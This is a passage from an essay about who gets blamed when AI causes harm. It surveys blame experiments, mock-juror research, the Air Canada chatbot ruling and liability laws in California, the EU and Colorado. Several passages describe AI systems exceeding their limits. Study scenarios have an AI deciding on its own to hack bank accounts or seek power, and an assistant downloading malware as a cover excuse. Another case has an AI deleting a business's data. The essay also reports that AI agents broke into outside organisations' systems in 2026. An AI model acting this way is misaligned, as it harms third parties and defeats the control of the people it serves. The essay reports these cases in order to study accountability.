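| Patients | 42.82 | 42.09 |

The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agentive version, which was expected to lower it. Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agentive wording makes people hold companies less responsible. They say the averages are uninformative because the ratings bunched at a few values, such as 50 and 100, so they rely on a statistical model that also accounts for each student's experience with AI. They report that in this model the agentive version lowered the company's responsibility, and that the effect was larger among students with more experience.

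A model like this lets the effect of wording vary with experience, so the main effect of wording is its effect at one particular level of experience. That can be negative even if the average effect on everybody is zero or positive. The published figures are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the effect applies to everybody and gets stronger with experience. The coefficient for wording and the coefficient for how its effect changes with experience have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), which normally means that the effect weakens or reverses as experience grows. The "experienced" students also weren't very experienced. Half of the sample rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, and "high" experience in the paper's graphs means anything above about 20.

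The experiment had only 57 students in one group and 65 in the other, too few to detect a modest effect on the average rating. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval that runs from a fall of about 5 points in the company's rating to a rise of about 11. So the wording may well make people blame companies slightly less, even though this experiment didn't find that effect.

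Another problem is that the texts differ in more than grammar. Only the agentive version explicitly mentions an error, and only the other version mentions that the data belonged to the company. A student could reasonably blame a company more for misusing its own data, regardless of which noun comes first in the sentence. So even if the groups had differed greatly, Petersen and Almor couldn't have known whether the grammar was the cause.

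### The portrait that no human made

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, over forty times its estimate. Christie's had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". A Paris collective called Obvious had chosen the image, printed it and put it up for sale. Obvious had apparently generated it by lightly adapting code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online. Neither Barrat nor the researchers who invented the method received any of the money.

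Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used the affair to find out what happens to the humans when people talk about the machine as an artist. Participants read about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool in the hands of a human artist, and the other as an artist in its own right. The work then either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and earned a fine. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI and of four kinds of people:

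| Who | Part in the artwork | Responsibility when the AI was an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Artist | Trained the algorithm on the pictures | Lower |
| Technologist | Created the learning algorithm | Higher |
| Curator | Chose the picture and took it to auction | No clear change |
| Crowd | Made the pictures the algorithm learned from | No clear change |

Participants also held the AI itself more responsible. When they divided $400,000 as a reward or a fine, the agent version again led them to assign more of any fine to the technologist and less to the artist.

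Participants held the technologist more responsible when the AI was described as an agent, whereas critics of human-like language would expect the builder to be blamed less. The technologist is the closest of the four to an AI company, and the artist is more like a customer who uses the company's product. Perhaps participants thought that if the machine was the real artist, whoever made it must have done something important. But people may judge an individual inventor differently from a corporation. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent version changed two things at once, because the AI did more by itself and was described in more human terms.

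Their result complicates the advice to call AI a tool. Readers of the tool version held the person using the AI more responsible, and the person who built it less responsible, than readers of the agent version did. If readers respond as they did to the portrait, Bender and Inie's preferred wording, "the students used ChatGPT," might lead them to blame the students more and OpenAI less.

### Blame as a share and blame as an amount

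Joo (2024), *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reports three studies whose results seem to contradict one another because participants gave their answers in different ways. In one study, 101 people read about an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was "Tony", described as a fun-loving guy who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. The others read about an AI with no name or personality. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. They assigned 10.2% to Tony and 5.8% to the nameless AI. The company's share was 23.2% in Tony's version and 29.5% in the other.

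Another of the studies, with 163 participants, gave the critics less support, because people didn't blame the company any less when the AI had a personality. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The AI with a personality was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog, and who puts hospital workers in the wrong order for vaccination or censors important news. Participants again blamed the AI more when it had a personality (3.03 against 2.36), but the company's rating was 6.04 with Tay and 5.63 without, a rise that chance could explain.

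When shares of blame must total 100%, a company's share can fall even if readers blame it as much as before. Suppose a reader thinks a company deserves 60 out of a possible 100 points of blame and nobody else deserves any. A differently worded report persuades this reader that the chatbot deserves 20 points too. The company's rating on a separate scale stays at 60, but its share of the total falls from 100% to 75%.

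The fixed total doesn't determine who loses points, however. In Tony's case the AI gained about 4 points and the company lost about 6, while the programmer gained nearly 3. So people may find it easier to let off a company than a programmer. Joo suggests that people find it harder to separate programmers from a system they worked on directly. The evidence that the company lost points is thin, though, because Joo tested only for a fall, and a test for a change in either direction would have missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Joo also advises caution because the results depend so much on how one measures blame.

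Shares of blame are still a suitable measure for some purposes. An American jury may have to divide fault into percentages, which then decide who pays what. A newspaper reader doesn't have to divide blame and can be furious with everyone. The vaccination story comes from a real case at Stanford's medical centre in 2020, where only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors were on the list for the first vaccines. The hospital's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". According to Joo, some of the doctors who protested chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them".

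Rating a person and an AI on separate scales doesn't guarantee that people judge them independently. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 participants read about a driver with an AI warning system. They held the driver less responsible for a crash if the system had been switched on, by 28 points on a 200-point scale, although they could have blamed the AI without blaming the driver less. When the warning device wasn't described as AI, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or just made the steering wheel vibrate. Participants assigned some responsibility to the AI even though they described it as a tool.

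That experiment supports Bender's suspicion of the word "AI" more than the complaint about human-like features, because a human voice had no effect. But the driver was the one who benefited, and the story included no company for participants to rate.

### Stories in which the company did something wrong

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself in a scenario where it hacks into bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more than the user (74 against 50).

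Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't run the tests. Participants held the developer about equally responsible in both versions, even though the AI chose the crime in one and followed orders in the other. Adding the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, particularly when the user had asked only for money.

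So people can consider an AI highly autonomous and still blame the company behind it. But these participants had just read that the company was negligent, and a reader of "AI hacks bank accounts" has no such information. Carro and Lagnado didn't test a version where the developer was careful, or one that didn't mention its conduct. Their result suggests that a reporter who wants readers to hold a company responsible should find out what the company tested before the release, and that including this information may matter more than the choice of verb.

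In one version, which was fairly close to the machine-god story, the AI develops a desire for power, works out that money would give it more influence, and hacks the banks on its own initiative. Participants blamed it no more than the AI that hacked because somebody had asked for money (73 against 74), and they blamed the user about as much as before. This version had no developer, so we can't tell from it whether stories about power-seeking machines protect their makers from blame.

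Blame can also spread from one machine to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, described a workplace assistant that deliberately downloads malware as an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a human with the same name. This could weaken accountability in a way the critics rarely discuss. If the public reacts to one company's bad chatbot by distrusting every chatbot, careful competitors bear some of the damage, and the company has less reason to be careful.

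### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

An AI system isn't a legal person, so an American jury can't assign it fault. A November 2026 study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined what happens to the blame that people would have given it. The researchers trained 199 Americans in the basic legal tests for negligence and asked each to act as a juror in two of four invented cases. In these cases, criminals use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man follows a diet plan that a friend got from a chatbot, an author's unpublished manuscript leaks, and an AI deletes a business's data.

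The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI couldn't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Some of these shares were tiny. One juror wrote that the AI "showed lack of care" and gave it 2% of the fault. Jurors also differed over how the AI related to its maker. One gave the AI 65% for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but wrote that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

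Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. How often this happened depends on how one thinks the blame should have been divided.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent that wipes a client's records, costing the client $100,000. A juror assigns 50% of the fault to the AI company, 20% to the accounting firm, 20% to the AI and 10% to the client, who kept no copies. The juror then has to reassign the AI's 20%. Assume the accounting firm and the AI company each pay for their own share and the client bears the rest.

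| Where the AI's 20% goes | Client | AI company | Accounting firm | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 70% | 20% | $90,000 |
| To everyone, in proportion | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | $87,500 |
| Mostly to the client | 25% | 50% | 25% | $75,000 |

In the second row, the juror divides each remaining share by 0.8 so that the three add up to 100% again, and the company pays $7,500 less than in the first row. Someone who believes the company should answer for everything its product does will count that as leakage, while someone who thinks the juror has just rescaled the numbers will count only the third row. In that row the company pays $20,000 less than in the first, with $15,000 of the difference coming from the client and $5,000 from the accounting firm.

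By the stricter standard for companies, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, or 73%. By the more lenient one, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%, excluding two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI, for which the calculation is impossible. The 27% is better evidence that jurors favour the company, because the higher figure includes people who only kept everyone else's shares in proportion. Some jurors instead put more blame on the company. One wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

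Even the 27% figure has a weakness, because every juror began with the AI on the list of parties to blame, where a real jury would never see it. Some jurors may have taken the AI's original share mainly from the victim or the user, in which case giving it back would only restore what they would have decided anyway. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues would have needed another group that never had the option of blaming the AI. A few of the shifts may also have happened only because people sometimes change their answers when asked a similar question twice.

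The team suggests that American states adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the full award from either. In the third row of the example, the client could then get the whole $75,000 from the AI company if the accounting firm went bankrupt. The client still wouldn't recover the $15,000 lost by bearing more of the fault.

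The study also tested whether people who see AI as human are more inclined to blame it. At the end, jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far they can feel pain and pleasure. Both ratings were at most weakly correlated with how much fault the jurors had given the AI (0.12 and 0.11, both compatible with zero). In Joo's correlational study of 180 people, the equivalent figures were 0.36 and 0.39. But Joo asked about the particular AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in daily life, and two thirds of their jurors rated its capacity for feeling at zero. A general belief that machines have minds may matter less than the impression a particular story gives. That would support the critics' concern about how journalists and companies tell such stories, but this study didn't vary the wording.

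### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described how companies can avoid blame when it falls on a person instead of the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents with automated systems in which the public held a person responsible who had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a definition quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

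Airline pilots are the clearest example. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for its operation throughout. When the automation fails, they may take the blame for events they only partly controlled. *This morning’s Observer column* lists others to whom Elish applies the idea, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Epstein and colleagues mention a smaller case, the airline employee whom passengers shout at when their flight is cancelled.

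Recent experiments suggest that people hold a worker more responsible for a team's failure when the worker's teammate is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In the scenario, a two-member team at a bank processes loan applications, and an audit finds the team responsible for a problem such as discrimination against applicants. Nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human about 7 to 14 points more of the responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human.

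Participants mainly seemed to reason that an AI is less free than a human to act on its own. How much of a mind they saw in it didn't explain the result. They answered on a slider with one team member at each end, so whatever the AI didn't get went to the human. The slider had no position for the bank or the company that sold it the AI, so participants who thought the bank should never have bought the system couldn't say so.

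So a company can escape blame when people see its product as an agent, a mistake that wording like "the AI discriminated against applicants" encourages. It can also escape blame when people see the product as a mere instrument and blame the nearest person instead, as "a loan officer used AI to discriminate" encourages them to do.

### How much of the critics' argument survives

Experiments by Joo and by Epstein and colleagues both found that human-like descriptions make people see an AI as more of an agent and blame it more. Petersen and Almor, who changed the wording more subtly, found no difference in blame on average. Giving an AI a name, a dog and a taste for hiking seems to affect blame more than changing the grammatical subject of a sentence. This suggests that the critics should worry more about chatbots with names and personalities than about the choice of verb in headlines.

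The critics' argument also requires that people blame the company less as a result, and the evidence for that is weak. In Joo's studies, the company's share of the blame fell when participants had to divide 100% among the parties, but not when they rated each party on a separate scale. In the art experiment, participants put more blame on the person closest to a builder. The claim could still be true, but these experiments don't justify the confidence with which Bender and Inie present it.

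Lower blame could mean less accountability, since the mock-juror study shows how a few percentage points can amount to thousands of dollars when a jury divides fault. But the study doesn't show that wording changes those percentages. None of these researchers examined whether companies choose human-like language because of its effect on blame.

A better experiment would start with one set of facts about one accident and change only the wording. The AI would be the subject of the important verbs in one version, the company in another, and the user in a third, while a fourth would describe what happened without naming a doer. Half of the participants would also read what the company had tested before the release, so that the researchers could compare the effect of that information with the effect of the wording. The researchers would vary mental words such as "knew" and "tried" separately from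 the grammar.

Participants would rate each party's blame on a separate scale, then say how much the company should pay and whether a regulator should investigate it. A separate group would divide the blame among the parties by percentage, half of them with the AI on the list and half without it. If ratings vary as much as they did for "Dr. A.I.", the researchers would need about 330 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

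If readers rated the company's blame lower on its own scale when the AI was the subject of the sentence, the critics would be right about readers in general. If only the company's percentage of the blame fell, the critics would be right about juries and others who have to divide a fixed total, and journalists could worry less about making AI the subject. Even this experiment would only test the effect of reading one article once, whereas the critics are concerned about people who read thousands of such sentences over many years. To study that, researchers could pay people to install a browser extension that rewrites AI headlines for several months, and then ask them about a new accident.

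## Do companies escape responsibility by pointing to the machine?

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused because it didn't allow claims after travel. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund. Moffatt then took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

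In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline's argument amounted "in effect" to calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The BBC attributed that description to the airline, but the words are Rivers's. According to Rivers, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but didn't explain why.

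Air Canada's comparison of its chatbot to its staff is a weak argument against paying, because employers generally have to answer for what their employees do at work. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror study, describe how strict this rule can be in the United States. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%, which passed the 60% threshold at which a victim in Pennsylvania can collect the full award from a single defendant. If courts treated a chatbot as an employee, the company would take on all of the chatbot's fault as well as its own.

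Rivers reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. A chatbot, Rivers wrote, is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had also blamed Moffatt, because the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

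Critics of human-like language can cite the Air Canada case as an example of a company trying to separate itself from its own chatbot, and their opponents can reply that the attempt failed. Neither side should put too much weight on one small claim, in which an employee represented the airline and gave no reasons for its main argument. The case also concerns Air Canada as the chatbot's deployer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision doesn't mention who built it.

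### "ChatGPT convinced Mr. Soelberg"

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's case because his mother's was already under way in a state court. The judge refused on 13 April 2026, ruling that the cases raised different questions. By then the state court had combined the mother's case with a dozen others against OpenAI. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more suits in San Francisco.

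OpenAI's argument in April was about procedure. It didn't involve blaming the chatbot, and the ruling doesn't settle who was responsible for the deaths.

The son's complaint alleges that "ChatGPT convinced Mr. Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him," and the judge wrote about whether the model "encourages" delusions. Bender and Inie would object to both verbs. But to win, the son's lawyers have to show that OpenAI's product helped to cause the deaths, and a sentence with ChatGPT as the subject makes that claim directly. OpenAI's lawyers would probably prefer "Mr. Soelberg used ChatGPT to develop his delusions," which also fits the guide's advice better.

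The complaint names the company at the top as a defendant, which reminds readers of its role. Newspaper headlines lack that reminder, so the critics may be right that human-like language hides the company there, even though lawyers can use the same wording against it.

### California bans a defence that had never worked

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the argument critics fear. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

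In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for a June 2025 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that they knew of no case in which a defendant had won by pointing to the machine. Their one example of an attempt was Air Canada, and they reproduced the BBC's version, so the legislators saw Rivers's words attributed to the airline.

Supporters still had a reason to act early. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the bill, didn't want to wait decades while companies tried new legal theories about autonomous AI. Even a bad argument can keep a grieving family in court for years if no judge has rejected it yet.

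Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might read the ban as excluding any evidence about what an AI did. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to address this. The current section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much others were at fault.

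Even if developers are banned from arguing that an AI acted on its own, they could still use part of that defence by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy up its files, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to do so. (Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did get into outside organisations' systems in 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues mention.) If the supplier sues the developer for negligence, it has to show that the developer didn't take ordinary care. The developer can reply that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, and the stranger the agent's behaviour was, the more convincing that will sound.

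A company's talk of dangerous AI could hurt it in court. If its chief executive has publicly warned that AI systems may do things their makers don't intend, the supplier's lawyers will want to read the warning to the jury. A general warning about humanity's future wouldn't prove that the company should have expected this break-in, but a test report describing similar behaviour might.

The law also doesn't make it easier to prove a case. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said so and called the bill a small step. People who sue still have to show what the company did wrong, usually with evidence the company holds.

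### Unexpected behaviour in European law

The European Union goes further. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must put into national law, treats software as a product, like a toaster or a car. A manufacturer is liable if its defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

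In the explanatory paragraphs of the text published by the Council of the EU, lawmakers write that a manufacturer that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Chan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the law on negligent hiring.

The first section imagined a chatbot that tells a user to take a harmful dose of a drug. Suppose this happens in Germany with a chatbot released in 2027 by an American company, and the user is badly hurt. The user has to prove the injury, the defect and the connection between them, but gets a good deal of help:

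- If the user's claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely. The user doesn't have to explain how the model works.
- The company can't escape because the fault appeared after the release, if it came from software the company still controls.
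- The company can't exclude its liability in the terms of use, and a list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

The company can challenge any of these presumptions. If another person's act contributed to the injury, the company still owes the victim the full amount, though a court may reduce it if the victim was also at fault. In the mock-juror study, some of the AI's share of the blame went to users and some to victims. Under the directive, only the blame assigned to victims could reduce the payment.

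One defence that could be important for AI is that a company isn't liable if it proves that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was on sale and under its control. Failing to test for the defect shouldn't be enough, because the defence depends on what it was possible to know. But Gebru argues that nobody can properly test a system with no defined task, and a company's lawyers might use that argument to claim that the defect couldn't have been discovered. Judges will have to decide how this defence fits with the statement that makers remain liable for unexpected behaviour.

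The directive also leaves out many harms that critics care about. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. It covers only individuals, so a firm whose records an AI agent deletes has to rely on other laws. It also doesn't apply to chatbots that were already on the market by 8 December until someone substantially modifies them. A big update, or even a system's continued learning, can count as a substantial modification, so the directive will probably soon apply to chatbots that companies keep changing.

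### Colorado and the second company

Even if companies can't blame the software, the one that developed it and the one that used it may blame each other. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses this for decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services. Someone who suffers illegal discrimination in one of these decisions can sue both companies, and the court divides the fault between them according to how much each contributed. The court assigns no fault to the software, and using it doesn't excuse breaking the law.

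Suppose an employer's screening program rejects an applicant because of her race, and the court awards her $100,000, finding the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant may lose that $30,000, because the law doesn't make either company pay the other's share unless existing law already required it.

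Colorado also voids contracts in which one of the companies agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. Otherwise a large developer might refuse to sell to a small employer that wouldn't sign one, and the division of fault would have no practical effect.

But developers are liable only for the uses they intended, advertised or agreed to. If a manager pastes job applications into a general chatbot whose terms forbid that use, the employer is responsible for the result and the developer generally isn't. This is reasonable if the developer really doesn't want the business. But the rule also gives every developer a reason to forbid risky uses in the small print, even if it expects customers to ignore the ban.

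Unlike most of Bender and Inie's replacement phrases, the law helps people find out who built the software. An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of such software has 30 days to explain what part it played and how the applicant can find out its name, version and developer. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, and for the first year legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and two fifths of one employee's time for it.

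The start date is 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May. The start date also depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). The draft rules came out for public comment in August.

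Davis Polk also notes that this law replaces an earlier Colorado act that would have required companies to take reasonable care, assess the impact of their systems and run programmes to manage the risks. The new law drops those requirements, so companies will have fewer duties than they expected, without anyone having to blame a machine. Compared with this change, the defence that California banned looks like a minor way of avoiding responsibility.

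### Ships, rivers and AI agents

All these laws assume that there is a company or a person behind the AI. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask what should happen when there isn't. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Volunteers all over the world wrote the code it is based on, so the victim can't find anyone to sue.

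Their solution comes from the law of the sea. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so in many places a person with a claim can sue the ship itself. The authorities "arrest" it, and if the owner doesn't turn up to pay, a court can order its sale. Nobody has to believe that the ship meant harm. A court could likewise treat an ownerless agent as a legal person, seize its money and shut down its software.

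Leibo and colleagues think of personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could be open to lawsuits without having a vote. Similarly, the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017, but no one can hold it to account for a flood. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people and mostly creates duties towards it. Their proposal for AI leaves out consciousness, so it doesn't depend on mistaking software for a mind. They also warn about products, such as artificial companions, that exploit people's tendency to see a person where there isn't one.

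If an AI became a legal person, its owners could try to shift their responsibility onto it. The California committee's analysis quotes a law review article by Michael Duffy, who warns against any development that lets those who profited from AI "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation".

The comparison with ships shows how this could happen. A ship is worth a lot of money, so the threat of losing it brings the owner to court. An AI agent might have only $5,000 in its account when it causes $1 million of harm. If the victim can sue only the agent, the victim gets $5,000 and whoever received the agent's earlier profits keeps them. Companies would soon learn to give each risky agent a separate legal identity and an almost empty account. A court can hold a ship in port, but seizing an agent may not stop its use, because someone else may have a copy of the software.

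Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring such agents to carry insurance and by letting victims also sue any owner. That leaves agents whose owner nobody can identify, which Leibo and colleagues also have in mind. If personhood benefited those owners, other owners would have a reason to become hard to identify. It might be simpler to hold people liable for launching an agent designed to keep running once nobody controls it, at least while those people are alive and have money.

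Legal personhood for AI might help in the rare case where there is nobody else to sue. But for the products people use today, there is always a company to sue, and personhood would mostly give that company a way to blame the AI.

### When the press does the pointing

xAI didn't blame Grok for the sexualised images that people made with it in January 2026, but a company may not need to. Newspapers reported the chatbot's "apology" as if it were a statement, so readers saw regret and a promise to fix the problem, while the company had committed itself to nothing. Had a spokesperson said the same words, a regulator could have asked xAI six months later what it had done about the safeguards.

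It isn't known whether readers thought any better of xAI as a result. Researchers have at least measured how common human-like wording is. Myra Cheng and colleagues built a tool for this in *AnthroScore* (2024). The tool removes the name of the technology from a sentence, so that "The model struggles with irony" begins with a gap. A language model then estimates how likely the gap is to contain a human pronoun, such as "he" or "she", and how likely it is to contain "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

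score = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

If the human pronouns have a probability of 0.2 and the non-human ones 0.1, the score is ln 2, or about 0.7. A score above zero means the sentence would suit a person better than a thing. Cheng and colleagues applied the tool to fifteen years of research papers and to news about them. The papers' scores rose over time and were highest for papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they covered.

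This seems to conflict with the more recent count by Mackiewicz and Aune, who found that news writers seldom pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with mental verbs. But the pronoun test should also pick up the sentences their count missed, such as "ChatGPT helps students", since "she helps students" is natural.

The scores don't measure how often an article also names the developer. A story headlined "Chatbot gives dangerous advice" may name the developer in its first line and give a lawyer's opinion of the developer in its second. To find out whether the press hides the builders, somebody would have to check whether each of several hundred reports of AI failures names the developer, describes what the developer did and includes its answer to questions.

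### "Claude-led"

Companies have the opposite motive when something goes well. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

An argument about credit began at once, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The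 New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

If Mestre's guess is right, "Claude-led" hides people in the way Bender and Gebru describe, but the people are Anthropic's own scientists, and the company chose to hide them. Anthropic sells Claude, so a discovery by Claude is a better advertisement than a discovery by biologists who used it. Air Canada wanted to distance itself from its chatbot's mistake, but Anthropic has no such wish when Claude is right, because everyone knows whose model it is.

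"Anthropic discovers enzyme" would be no fairer to the Copenhagen team than "Claude discovers enzyme". Judging the team's claim would require knowing what they had typed into Claude and when, what instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, and whether the agents could have found the enzyme from public databases alone. Similarly, Christie's would have left out Robbie Barrat just as completely if it had credited the *Edmond de Belamy* portrait to the collective that sold it rather than to an algorithm.

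Mathematicians have to decide who gets credit for work done with AI, because every paper needs a list of authors and by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes three customs. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

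An author gets credit for a paper and is also the person readers write to when they find a gap in it. Claude can write a reply, perhaps a good one, but it can't lose its reputation or its job if the reply is wrong. Readers can hold OpenAI to what it publishes, but if they see only the company's name, they won't know which employees checked the argument. Under the Leiden rule, readers always have somebody to ask, but a mathematician may end up as sole author of a proof whose main idea came from a machine, which misleads readers about how the work was done.

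A computer-checked proof reduces the problem, because readers don't have to trust the person who signed it that each step follows. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the theorem the paper announces. A paper could name that person separately and describe what the AI contributed, so that the AI's role is recorded and a human is still responsible for the work.

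## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms, and whom does it help?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploited labour and concentrated power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that governments regulating "a future fantasy" will give up on "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

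The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean that the public worries less about those harms, that funders and lawmakers neglect them, or that the leading AI companies profit. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might stay as worried as ever about biased hiring software while a congressional committee spends its limited hearing time on superintelligence.

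### What readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 British and the rest American. They took real headlines and opening lines from the news and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

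Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The June experiment repeated all three questions with 4,800 people.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, first experiment | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
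| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If extinction stories pushed present harms out of people's minds, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in June. Of the six figures, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction.

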